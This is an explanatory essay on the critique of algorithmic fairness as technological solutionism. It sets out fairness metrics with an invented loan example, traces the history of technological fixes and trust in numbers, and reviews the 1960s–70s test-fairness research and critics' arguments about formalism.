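# Technological solutionism and the treatment of fairness as a mathematical problem

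## How fairness became something to compute, and what critics object to

Algorithmic fairness is the research field that defines, measures and tries to enforce fairness in automated decisions, such as who gets a loan or who waits for trial in jail. Most of the field developed within computer science during the 2010s and adopted that discipline's way of working. Researchers express fairness as a formula, use it to score a system, and then look for a system with a better score.

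Critics, many of whom work in the field, see this as a case of technological solutionism, the tendency to treat social problems as ones that technology can solve, often by redefining them until it can. Their main worry is what happens to a question of justice once it is turned into an equation, rather than whether the mathematics is correct. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, allow that the proofs may be sound. To follow the critics' argument, one needs to know roughly what the equations are, and the example of a bank loan is enough to explain most of them.

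### From loan records to a score

A bank cannot know whether a new applicant will repay, but it has records of thousands of earlier borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and of whether each one repaid. A model is a rule with adjustable numbers that turns this kind of information about a person into an estimate of how likely they are to repay. In training, a computer adjusts the numbers until the estimates closely match what earlier borrowers did, ideally without matching so closely that the rule fails on new applicants. The model then gives each new applicant a score, such as an 83% chance of repaying, and the bank lends to everyone above some cutoff.

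Somebody first has to decide what counts as not repaying. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and counted people as in default if they left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. A score of 620, a common cutoff on the scale from 300 to 850, corresponds to a default rate of 18% by that definition, but about 2% if only defaults on an individual new loan count. Hardt and colleagues used the broader definition because the higher rate made their illustration clearer, but for a bank the same choice would be a matter of policy.

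Choices like this are part of formalisation, which means turning a general aim, such as hiring fairly, into explicit inputs, goals and rules. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants the "most qualified applicant". Anyone who builds a model to rank the applicants has to define that phrase, even if the employer never has.

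To test its model, the bank holds back some old files during training and later checks the model's predictions against them. If the prediction matches the file for 1,640 borrowers out of 2,000, the accuracy is 82%. Cooper and Abrams describe this kind of accuracy as "label alignment", because it measures only agreement with the recorded outcomes. The records may be wrong, and more often for some people than for others. Errors in recorded outcomes that differ between groups are called label bias. Cooper and Abrams give a deliberately simplified example based on redlining, the American practice of denying loans to qualified Black applicants. If the files mark those applicants as likely defaulters, repeating the mistake will raise a model's accuracy score. Records can also be incomplete. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) point out in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that a lender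 may know the characteristics of many applicants but the repayment outcomes of relatively few, and of fewer in some groups than in others.

### Fairness as a gap between two numbers

A fairness metric is a formula that scores how equally a system treats groups or individuals. Group fairness metrics compare results across groups such as sexes or races. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the 2,000 held-back files are split evenly between two groups, and the bank applies its model to them as if they were new applicants.

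| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 800 (80%) | 600 (60%) |
| Approved, among those who repaid | 720 (90%) | 450 (75%) |
| Approved, among those who defaulted | 50 (25%) | 80 (20%) |
| Approved in all | 770 (77%) | 530 (53%) |

The base rate, meaning the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. One metric simply compares how many people in each group get a loan. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, write it as

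$$FS = |P[D=1 \mid a=0] - P[D=1 \mid a=1]|$$

where $D=1$ stands for approval and $a$ for the group. Here the score is 24 percentage points. A score of zero would be demographic parity, also known as statistical parity. Hardt and colleagues preferred to look only at the people who repay and to ask whether they get loans at the same rate whatever their group, a standard they named equal opportunity. On that metric the gap is 15 points. Among the defaulters it is 5 points, again in favour of group A, whose defaulters have the better chance of a loan.

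All of these gaps are measured on the same 2,000 decisions. Most fairness criteria cannot be met at the same time, so someone has to choose among them. Wilms and Heitz remark that this need to choose makes algorithmic fairness a philosophical problem as well as a mathematical one.

Individual fairness instead requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) defined this mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Let $d(x,y)$ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different two applicants are for the purposes of the decision. In the simplest version, their chances of approval may differ by at most $d(x,y)$. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%. Choosing $d$ is difficult because someone has to decide how similar any two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues imagined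 that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they considered justifying the assumption that such a measure is available to be among the hardest parts of their scheme.

### Steel, cars and planes

Dwork and colleagues also wrote fair classification as an optimisation problem, which means finding the choice that gives the highest or lowest value of a chosen quantity, called the objective function, within set limits. Their objective function is the expected loss of the company that uses the classifications, and the limit is the rule about similar people. The lender therefore pursues its own interest within a limit that protects the applicant. Researchers can also write fairness into the objective function directly, as Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) explain in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*.

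Cooper and Abrams introduce optimisation with a firm that has a fixed amount of steel and can build cars or planes from it. On a graph with the number of cars on one axis and the number of planes on the other, a curve runs through the largest combinations the steel allows. The firm doesn't have enough steel to reach any point above the curve, and at any point below it, the same steel could make more cars or more planes. On the curve, the firm can build more planes only by building fewer cars. Economists call this trade-off curve a Pareto frontier, the set of options in which one goal cannot improve without some loss of another.

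The firm still has to choose a point on its curve. If it wants profit and knows what cars and planes sell for, the prices will usually determine which point it chooses.

In the bank's version of the chart, accuracy replaces cars and fairness replaces planes. Each model the bank could build is a point. The bank can discard any model that is worse than an available alternative on both measures. The remaining models form the curve, along which more fairness means less accuracy. The chart is still commonly used. Wilms and Heitz draw it with the decision-maker's benefit in place of accuracy, and use it to ask how much of that benefit is attainable at a given level of fairness. The question also has a legal use, because a discrimination case may depend on whether the decision-maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality.

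Fairness has no market price, so somebody must supply a weight. Fallah and colleagues show this openly. They call their two groups red and blue, put the red group's prediction error $x$ on one axis and the blue group's error $y$ on the other, and have a planner minimise

$$\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If 90% of the population is red, a natural setting is $\lambda = 0.9$, which weights each group by its size. A planner who fears that the larger group will overshadow the smaller might set $\lambda = 0.5$ and weight the groups equally. Each setting has its own best model. The planner's values have to decide between the settings.

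Using credit-score data, Hardt and colleagues calculated how much of the maximum possible profit a lender would keep under different rules. A single cutoff for all races kept 99.3%, equal opportunity 92.8% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds, which is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires equal approval rates across races among defaulters as well as repayers, kept 80.2%. The figures do not show a single trade-off between profit and fairness, since each rule defines fairness differently. They also measure only the lender's profit, not what a loan is worth to the family that gets it.

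### Three claims in the critique

Critics make three main claims about this way of working, and each can be true or false independently of the others. For example, a paper might set out a hundred options and make only modest claims about them, yet its funding could still have gone to a better remedy.

The authority claim, in Cooper and Abrams's version, is that treating fairness mathematically places it "within the realm of 'science'" and so gives it the legitimacy that people associate with science. This is a claim about how people react, so an experimenter can test it by showing the same decision to two groups and showing one of them a formula as well, or a statement that the system passed a fairness test. The claim is supported if that group accepts the decision more readily, and weakened if it reacts no differently or trusts the decision less. Researchers can also check whether officials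 and vendors in real disputes cited a fairness score to defend a system, and whether anyone gave way. Research papers can show that their writers sought scientific authority, but they are weak evidence that the writers gained it.

Cooper and Abrams also supply the optimum claim, that the language of optimisation implies that a single best answer exists. Mathematicians can establish whether a fairness problem has one best answer, and under what assumptions. Close reading can show whether researchers and officials talk as though it does. A trade-off curve appears to offer a range of options, so the claim would be weaker if researchers routinely drew the curve and left the choice to others. It would be stronger if they settled on a metric or a weight without mentioning that anyone chose it, or if officials presented the result of such a choice as the answer.

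The displacement claim is that technical work on fairness crowds out non-technical remedies. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, warn of a "solutionism trap", the failure to see that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. They reason from the idea of a sociotechnical system, a technology together with the people, institutions and rules through which it has its effects. A risk score affects a defendant only through a judge, who may follow it, ignore it or depart from it in a biased way. If fairness is a property of the whole system, the right fix could be to any part of it, and people who start from the model never consider whether to build one. Abebe and colleagues, who otherwise defend a place for computing in social change, worry that equalising college offers across groups could become a "less ambitious substitute"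 for better teaching in high schools in poor neighbourhoods.

Displacement is the hardest of these claims to test, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Counting fairness papers and finding that most are technical would not show that any school went without a teacher. An institution that dropped or postponed another remedy because it had a fairer model would be much better evidence. A city that measured how unfair its system was and then scrapped it, or spent the money on something else, would count against the claim.

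### Being accepted and deserving acceptance

"Legitimacy", the word Cooper and Abrams use for what mathematics confers, has two senses, and the authority claim is easy to misread unless they are separated. The sociologist Max Weber used the word to describe what people believe. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, a regime is legitimate when the people under it have a certain faith in it. Most political philosophers use the word for a standard of justification, which a regime can fail however many people believe in it. David Beetham's view doesn't fit neatly into either sense, because he held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which takes more than their believing in it. The distinction is still clear enough to use for automated decisions. A decision or decision-maker has perceived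 legitimacy when people believe it deserves acceptance, whether or not it does.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse being legitimate with being seen as legitimate. As examples of the difference, they cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public regarded as upstanding until their misconduct came out. They expect automated systems to be especially prone to this gap, because people seldom re-examine what they deal with every day, firms often keep the workings secret, and automation conveys an "illusion of objectivity". The last reason is close to the authority claim, and they take it from earlier work without testing it.

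Surveys and experiments can measure only whether people see a system as legitimate. People may accept a system that wrongs them or reject one that would have treated them better than the old arrangement. A good score on a fairness metric does not show that a system deserves acceptance either. In their textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan separate the question of how a system treats different groups from the question of whether anyone should use it at all. They note that making facial analysis equally accurate for every race does not answer people who object to its use for oppression. They add that many firms find it fairly easy to equalise decisions between groups without addressing that objection.

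## The history behind the critique: technological fixes, solutionism and trust in numbers

The critique of algorithmic fairness draws on older arguments, most of them unrelated to machine learning, about dams, birth control, city planning and Victorian science lectures. Not all of these arguments support the critics. The historian Theodore Porter's account of why officials rely on numbers gives a reason both to doubt the authority claim and to take it seriously. Psychologists had already tried to define fairness by formula in the 1960s and 1970s, and there is a record of how that attempt ended.

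### Weinberg's case for the fix

*Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) dates the term "technological fix" to 1965 and credits it to Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Weinberg meant the term as praise, though critics now use it as an insult. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he argued that a social problem exists because many people behave in ways that society finds unacceptable. The traditional remedy is to persuade or force them to behave differently, which is slow and often fails. A technical project depends on far fewer decisions. For example, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. Weinberg therefore asked how many social problems engineers could get around by turning them into technical ones.

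An intrauterine device, for example, requires only one decision, while the contraceptive pill requires one every day. A safer car protects drunk drivers whom road-safety campaigns have not reached. Desalinated seawater would let Southern Californians keep their lawns and swimming pools without taking water from anyone else. Weinberg's boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had done more for peace than religious leaders because it left no rational alternative to peace. He also suggested, as a "really fanciful" idea, giving free air conditioning to every Black family in Watts, a district of Los Angeles, on the theory that race riots are linked to hot weather. This example comes closest to the critics' worry about fairness, because it would treat riots as a problem of temperature and leave everything else in Watts unchanged.

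Weinberg admitted that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another. He wrote that "Technology will never replace social engineering", and claimed only that it gives reformers more options and more time. This position is more modest than the one critics of solutionism usually attack.

Two of Weinberg's asides are more relevant to the displacement claim than his main argument is. He noticed that a neat solution draws attention to the problem it solves, and doubted that people would have worried so much about running short of energy if nuclear power had not been available. He also urged the government to use its laboratories on social problems, partly because it already had them. The same reasoning suggests that a society with many computer scientists will tend to notice the injustices that computer scientists can work on. It does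 not establish that other remedies are neglected as a result, and Weinberg expected technological fixes to make social remedies easier to carry out.

### Problems that do not say when to stop

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber argued that people usually cannot agree on when a public policy problem has been solved, although Weinberg had taken for granted that they could. They called a chess problem or an equation "tame" because people can agree on when someone has solved it. Most planning problems, they argued, are "wicked", by which they meant tricky rather than evil. Suppose a city wants to reduce poverty. If poverty means low income, the planners have to explain why incomes are low, and they might blame the regional economy, poor schooling or ill health. Each explanation points to a different remedy,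 so in stating the problem the planners largely choose what to do about it.

The proposed answers are better or worse, not true or false, and people with different interests and values will disagree about which are better. The planners also have no stopping rule, meaning no test for whether they have finished. They stop because they run out of time, money or patience.

The bank's optimisation problem does have a stopping rule, because the computer stops when it can find no permitted model with a better score. But people have to decide first which groups to compare, which records to trust and which metric to use, and all the difficulty that Rittel and Webber describe lies in those decisions. If they were right, we would expect researchers to keep producing new definitions of fairness without agreeing on one. However, the same argument applies to speed limits and minimum wages, which also use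 a number to cut short a dispute that has no true answer, and few people think legislators should avoid numbers for that reason.

Evgeny Morozov gave solutionism its current meaning in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). One of his examples is BinCam, a rubbish bin with a camera in the lid that photographs what a household throws away and posts the pictures to Facebook, so that shame and competition will make people recycle more. Morozov objected to technologists recasting social situations as neat problems with "definite, computable solutions", or as processes that the right algorithm could easily optimise. Some of what they want to remove, such as inefficiency and ambiguity, may be useful.

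Morozov's critique adds two things to the older idea of the technological fix. Weinberg mostly began with problems that people already recognised, such as war or drought, and looked for a cheaper way to deal with them, whereas Morozov complains that what counts as a problem now depends on the available technology. Weinberg also recommended fixes because they left people's habits alone, while BinCam is designed to change them through constant monitoring.

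Selbst and colleagues' "solutionism trap" closely resembles Morozov's argument. Applied to lending, that argument suggests that researchers will define unfairness as a gap between two approval rates because a programmer can close such a gap, and will lose sight of whatever doesn't fit the formula. Morozov offers limited evidence of how often this happens, and even some reviewers sympathetic to his project complained that he relied on anecdotes.

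### Numbers as an answer to distrust

The authority claim assumes that mathematics lends prestige to whoever uses it. Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues instead that officials calculate because other people don't trust their judgement. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, illustrates this with American accountants. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of the profession's leaders argued that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on an accountant's professional opinion. Government regulators wanted standard categories instead, and the accountants largely lost. Porter concludes that a profession allowed only to calculate is weak, since members of an elite are allowed to use their discretion. He adds that accountants still make many judgements, which their routine-looking figures conceal.

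Porter's main example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways in the United States. According to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone. Cost-benefit methods came in partly to give "public evidence of fairness" in the choice of projects. From 1936 the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could be authorised. Electricity companies and railroads, which disliked competition from public dams and canals, then sent representatives to Congress to challenge the figures. They asked how the Corps had sampled freight traffic and what interest rates it had assumed. As Porter tells it, they won few of these disputes but made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

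The worst fight was over a dam on the Kings River in California. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency for irrigation, wanted to build it. A presidential directive required the project to be assigned according to the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits. But each agency measured benefits in its own way, and the two methods gave contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open dispute lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods seemed necessary to avoid another fight like it, and agencies gave up some of their autonomy to get them.

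If Porter is right, fairness metrics should appeal most to institutions under suspicion, such as a welfare office accused of discrimination or a company that sells risk scores to courts. Officials whose discretion is secure need them less. Opponents of the institutions under suspicion would also be likely to learn to respond with their own metrics. The Kings River case also suggests that parties can settle a dispute with a number only after they agree on how to compute it, and fairness researchers have no such agreement.

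Porter's account gives the authority claim mixed support. He argues that economists may work close to power because people assume that rules dictate their results, which he describes as "power grounded in a presumption of impotence". A fairness formula could win acceptance in the same way, because it seems to limit an official's discretion, even if no one is impressed by science. An experiment in which people trusted a decision more after seeing a formula would not distinguish between these explanations unless researchers also asked them why.

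Doing without numbers also has drawbacks. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts America's open, quantitative and adversarial regulation with a British style that relied on private understandings. The reviewer attributes the "mad cow" epidemic largely to government complacency, including a failure to create a database of affected cattle. Similarly, if a lender never counts its refusals by race, nobody can show from its records that it discriminates.

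While Porter writes mostly about people who had to calculate, Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, looks at people who campaigned for the standing of science. Scientists do what he calls boundary-work when they publicly describe science in a way that sets it apart, favourably, from a rival activity. This can gain them authority and jobs, deny both to rivals, or protect their research from political interference.

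Gieryn's first case is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when posts and laboratories for British scientists were scarce. The church was one obstacle to him. When the clergy took credit for the Prince of Wales's recovery from typhoid, Tyndall encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for the patients of a single hospital and investigators would compare death rates before and after. Nobody carried it out, but the proposal caused a furious debate. Engineers were another obstacle, because many Britons believed that steam engines and telegraphs owed little to scientific research, which made it hard to argue that the public should pay for research. Gieryn argues that scientists can present science as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, depending on which description serves them in the dispute at hand. It helps, for example, to stress experiment when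 arguing with clergy and theory when arguing with engineers. Weinberg also adjusted his message to his audience, sounding cautious about the feasibility of fixes when he wrote for social scientists and optimistic when he addressed engineering graduates.

Fairness researchers have similar choices. In a grant application, they might stress how a formula can help people whom banks turn away. When someone objects to the values behind the formula, the same researchers might reply that they only supply the mathematics and that policymakers must choose. Boundary-work would explain why both statements appear, sometimes from the same people, but it would not show whether either is sincere. Tyndall's claims for science outraged churchmen and even some scientists.

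### Fairness by formula, 1966 to 1976

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in American employment and in universities that took federal money, the tests that employers and colleges relied on came under suspicion. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces how psychologists and education researchers responded. Much of their work resembles current computer science research on fairness.

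In 1966, T. Anne Cleary proposed a definition of test bias. If a college uses one formula to predict all students' grades from their admission test scores, the test is biased when the predictions for some group are consistently too high or too low. Cleary checked the SAT, the standard American admission test, at three colleges and found little sign of bias against Black students. Later and larger studies found that it predicted higher grades for them than they went on to get. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this doesn't show the test is unbiased, because the grades may be more biased than the SAT is. The same problem came up again about half a century later under the name label bias.

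By the early 1970s researchers had moved from defining unfairness to defining fairness. Robert Thorndike compared the number of people selected from a group with the number who would have succeeded. Nancy Cole looked at the share of the eventual successes whom the test let through. Robert Linn described, without recommending it, a comparison of how many of those selected went on to succeed. The invented loan files from the previous section give these results:

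| Definition | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike, 1971 | Approvals divided by repayers | 770/800 = 0.96 | 530/600 = 0.88 |
| Cole, 1973 | Share of repayers approved | 90% | 75% |
| Linn, 1973 | Share of approved borrowers who repaid | 94% | 85% |

The bank is too strict with group B by Thorndike's and Cole's definitions, but it looks too lenient by Linn's, because group B's approved borrowers default more often. Cole's definition is what Hardt and colleagues named equal opportunity in 2016. Their stricter standard, equalized odds, had already appeared in a 1976 article by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick.

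Richard Darlington had shown in 1971 that several of these ideas conflict. He restated them as correlations, numbers between −1 and 1 that measure how closely two things vary together. Let $\rho_{AY}$ be the correlation between group and real success, $\rho_{RY}$ the correlation between test score and real success, and $\rho_{AR}$ the correlation between group and test score. The definitions then require different values of $\rho_{AR}$:

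$$\text{Cleary: } \frac{\rho_{AY}}{\rho_{RY}} \qquad \text{Thorndike: } \rho_{AY} \qquad \text{Darlington's third: } \rho_{AY}\,\rho_{RY} \qquad \text{parity: } 0$$

Under Darlington's third definition, a test is fair if group makes no difference to the scores of equally successful people. If the correlation between group and success ($\rho_{AY}$) is 0.2 and the correlation between score and success ($\rho_{RY}$) is 0.5, a fair test's scores must have a correlation with group of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 0, depending on the definition. Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only when the test predicts success perfectly or when group and success are unrelated. Thorndike's value always falls between Cleary's and that of Darlington's third definition, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

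He proposed that decision-makers state, as a number $k$, how much accuracy they would give up for more diversity, and then look for the test that is "culturally optimum" given that number. Petersen and Novick also came to favour maximising the expected social benefit of selection, which could include the benefit of reducing disadvantage. Linn wrote in 1976 that "Values are implicit in the models" and asked his colleagues to deal with them explicitly. These researchers wrote about an optimum but insisted that it depended on a value judgement. Vocabulary alone therefore cannot support the optimum claim, which also needs evidence that present-day researchers leave the judgement out or that their readers miss it.

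In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to test fairness. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that research on mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped afterwards. Looking back in 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky found that the field had produced no generally agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair and no broad technical solution. Hutchinson and Mitchell think that researchers had no clear way to choose between the competing definitions, and that the work lost touch with the needs of law and politics. Their explanation is an interpretation based largely on what the researchers wrote, but the result is what Rittel and Webber would have predicted.

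One technical method that did last, differential item functioning, compares people from different groups who have the same ability and flags a question if one group is more likely to get it right. Test makers usually measure ability by the total score on the test, which makes the analysis manageable but means the method could miss bias that affects every question to the same degree. Morozov's critics and admirers could both cite this example, because the researchers found a problem they could solve and improved tests by solving it, but it was a smaller problem than the one they started with.

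Psychologists worked on fairness formulas alongside political efforts to limit testing, but this history offers little evidence about whether one weakened the other. In 1969 the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests, and in 1974 the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, demanded one for tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias. The formulas did not push either demand out of public view. Defenders of testing had a separate argument, that interviews would be even more subjective, and lawsuits over tests continued into the 1980s.

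In 1981 the United States Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, began to adjust test scores by "race-norming". It ranked each applicant only against others of the same ethnic group, so that someone who did better than 70% of that group received the same adjusted score whatever the group's average. The agency introduced the adjustment without public debate. By the mid-1980s it was hotly disputed, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The statistical procedure let officials act quietly for some years, but it lacked the authority to persuade the public once the dispute began.

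### When a technological fix works

In 2008, Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, and the economist Richard Nelson published three rules for technological fixes in *Nature*, the best defence of such fixes since Weinberg's. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains their central comparison, between vaccines and the teaching of reading. Vaccines prevent disease reliably, even in what they call America's "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system. The teaching of reading has also been researched a great deal, yet no method has won lasting or widespread acceptance.

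The rules are meant to identify problems that resemble vaccination. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship between the problem and its solution, as a vaccine does. People must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. And research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists, as vaccine research has for more than two centuries. Sarewitz and Nelson were prepared to accept unpopular conclusions from the rules. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, notes that on climate change they favoured concentrating research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, ahead of low-carbon energy.

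Fair lending as a whole fails the rule about cause and effect. A constraint on the bank's model changes who gets approved, but it doesn't correct wrong records, raise low incomes or reach people who never apply, and it can fail if loan officers ignore the score. Fair lending also fails the rule about criteria because the same decisions can look too strict or too lenient depending on the definition, as the table above shows. It comes closest to meeting the rule about a technical core, since the methods for training a model and searching for a better score are much the same for loans, bail and hiring. But someone must still choose the groups, the outcome and the metric again for each new use.

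A technical fix can work much better on a narrower problem. Suppose a program that matches faces to passport photographs makes more mistakes with dark-skinned travellers because its training pictures included few of them. Retraining it on a more representative set of pictures addresses the cause directly, anyone can count the mistakes, and the technical core is well established. The fix is a sensible remedy for the errors, whether or not one thinks the program should be used at all. Rejecting it as solutionism would leave travellers with a worse system for as long as the program stayed in use.

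*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, by Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, shows that meeting the rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, discovered the battery without a supporting theory or a standard technical core to build on. Fairness researchers could be equally lucky, but the rules do limit what people should promise in the meantime. When a problem doesn't meet them, Sarewitz told Arizona State University, scientists should present their work as basic research, with success possible only in the long term and a significant chance of failure. A mathematician who proves that two fairness metrics conflict can easily follow that advice, but it is harder for a company that advertises a hiring test as fair.

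## What critics found in the assumptions of fairness papers

Several critics have examined fairness papers to see whether the researchers promise too much. Close reading can show that a paper rests on a doubtful assumption, but not that anyone suffered because of it. To show how common the assumption is, critics also need to explain how they chose the papers.

The best-known critics belong to the field. Selbst and four colleagues describe themselves as "scholars who have been invested in doing this work". Two of the five, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, a 2015 paper that the group uses as one of its examples. The group calls most individual contributions "excellent on their own terms" but criticizes the general method.

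### Five traps

Fairness researchers begin with abstraction, the programmer's habit of treating a system as a black box and describing it only by its inputs and outputs. They usually draw the box around the model, its data and its predictions, and leave out the court or employer that uses them. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of the court or employer, so calling the model itself fair is a category error. They describe five traps that follow from this error.

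Researchers fall into the framing trap when they guarantee a property of a score even though a person makes the final decision. A tool might come with a promise that certain cutoffs will keep a racial gap below some percentage, but that can fail if judges follow the score only some of the time. The portability trap is moving a tool from one setting to another, such as from hiring to bail, as if fairness meant the same thing in both. In the ripple effect trap, designers fail to foresee how a tool will change the institution that adopts it. For example, punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, and a score that measures only dangerousness may lead judges to neglect the others. The formalism and solutionism traps are the most relevant here because they concern the use of mathematics and whether to build a tool at all.

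The formalism trap is the assumption that a formula can capture the full meaning of fairness. One difficulty is that people cannot use mathematics alone to choose between conflicting definitions. When a program screens résumés, wrongly rejecting a candidate ends that person's chances, while wrongly passing one gives the employer a little extra work at the interview. When a program assesses defendants, wrongly labelling someone as dangerous can keep a harmless person in jail. The two settings call for attention to different errors, and the formulas don't show which setting they are being used in.

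A deeper difficulty is that any formula may be inadequate, because fairness is partly a matter of procedure. An American employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but may lawfully fire the same person for another reason, although the outcome is identical. The 80% guideline used in American employment law shows what a formula can leave out. Regulators take it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. If the invented loan files from the first section were job applications, group B's approval rate of 53% would be only 69% of group A's 77%, and the employer would fall short of the guideline. The employer could then reply that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the complainant could answer that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. The 2015 paper turned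 the 80% guideline into a formal measure, which includes the comparison of selection rates but not the arguments that follow it.

Selbst and colleagues add that fairness depends on context, since only a society's history explains why sorting people by race wrongs them in a way that other sorting doesn't. They also argue that fairness is open to dispute, and that campaigns, elections and court cases keep changing what people accept as fair. Writing one definition into code takes a side in the dispute, and doing so "without transparent process violates democratic ideals". Because this objection is mostly about process, it applies much less to a legislature that openly adopts a fairness metric and can repeal it than to a vendor's engineer who picks one on a deadline.

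### When not to start with a model

The solutionism trap is to start from a model without ever asking whether to build one. Selbst and colleagues accept that researchers who start this way can work outwards to include more of the model's surroundings, and sometimes reach useful claims about fairness. But the group thinks modelling is the wrong way to start in two situations, however much researchers refine the model afterwards.

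Critics argue that fairness is hard to model in two situations. The first is when people disagree politically about what fairness requires, or keep changing their minds, because a model needs a fixed definition and "Code calcifies." The second is when an accurate model would need more computation or information than anyone could have. To model fairness in pretrial release, a designer would have to know how police, prosecutors and judges have biased the records, whether missing a court date is mostly a sign of poverty, whether elected judges respond to political shifts, and how the local population will change. Without that knowledge, critics argue, approximations are "as likely to make things worse as better".

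They give no evidence for those odds, and the effects of the alternatives are uncertain too. They want designers to consider releasing people charged with nonviolent crimes by default, for example, but nobody can fully predict what that policy would do either. Their argument therefore supports comparing the options more than banning models. Their practical advice is similar. They ask designers to weigh a proposed risk score against current human decisions and against policies that would make the score unnecessary, and they accept that building one may be unavoidable where the law requires it, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing.

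The trap explains how displacement could happen when a team of programmers overlooks default release, but it includes no example of a court that considered default release and dropped the idea because a fairer score was available.

### Solving a problem by redefining it

Selbst and colleagues use a theory from the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker to explain how a whole field could fall into the formalism trap. When a technology is new, different groups want it for different purposes and disagree about what would count as success. The disagreement eventually ends, which Pinch and Bijker call closure, but it can end without anyone having solved the original problem. In rhetorical closure, influential groups describe the problem as solved and move on, sometimes by redefining it to suit a solution they already have.

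Suppose applicants complain that a bank turns away people like them who would repay. The bank's engineers restate the complaint as a 15-point gap in approval rates among recorded repayers. They adjust the cutoffs until the gap is below one point, and the bank announces that its lending is fair. But the loan files leave out anyone a branch manager discouraged from applying. If the complaint was partly about those people, the engineers have answered a different complaint. They have changed the problem of fairness into "one that a computer can solve", as Selbst and colleagues put it.

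In 2019 they presented this as a danger, because researchers were still choosing between definitions. They worried that the field would become "accidental kingmakers" by listening mainly to groups with access to it, such as companies that build risk scores, while defendants had little voice. More recent papers suggest that the question is still open, though the usual way of posing it has changed little. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, describes the common approach as maximising accuracy subject to a limit on differences in errors between groups. A review of the technical literature, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), recommends drawing on law and on human-centred research instead of treating trade-offs "solely as technical optimization problems". This recommendation suggests that the field has not yet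 done so, and that not everyone agrees formulas are enough.

### From a trade-off to a best answer

Cooper and Abrams examine the papers that set fairness against accuracy. They argue that researchers choose to frame the two as a trade-off but tend to treat it as a discovery. In experiments, models that score better on fairness often score worse on accuracy, so researchers assume a trade-off and plot it as a curve. Few of them establish in theory that the two must conflict. Because the curve treats any gain in one as a loss in the other, researchers overlook the possibility that the accurate decision is also the fair one.

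The curve also affects how researchers describe the trade-off. Many write about the "cost of fairness", meaning the accuracy they lose by imposing it, though they could equally write about the cost of accuracy. Cooper and Abrams think the usual phrase implies that fairness has to be justified while accuracy does not.

Critics argue that stating fairness mathematically lends it the legitimacy of science, and that the language of trade-offs and optimisation makes it seem "reasonable to try to solve for an 'optimal,' best answer". In their view, this gives research on algorithmic fairness a special standing that other disciplines lack, because those fields have long studied fairness without "solving" it. The critics doubt that methods for allocating steel can be applied to hiring without trouble.

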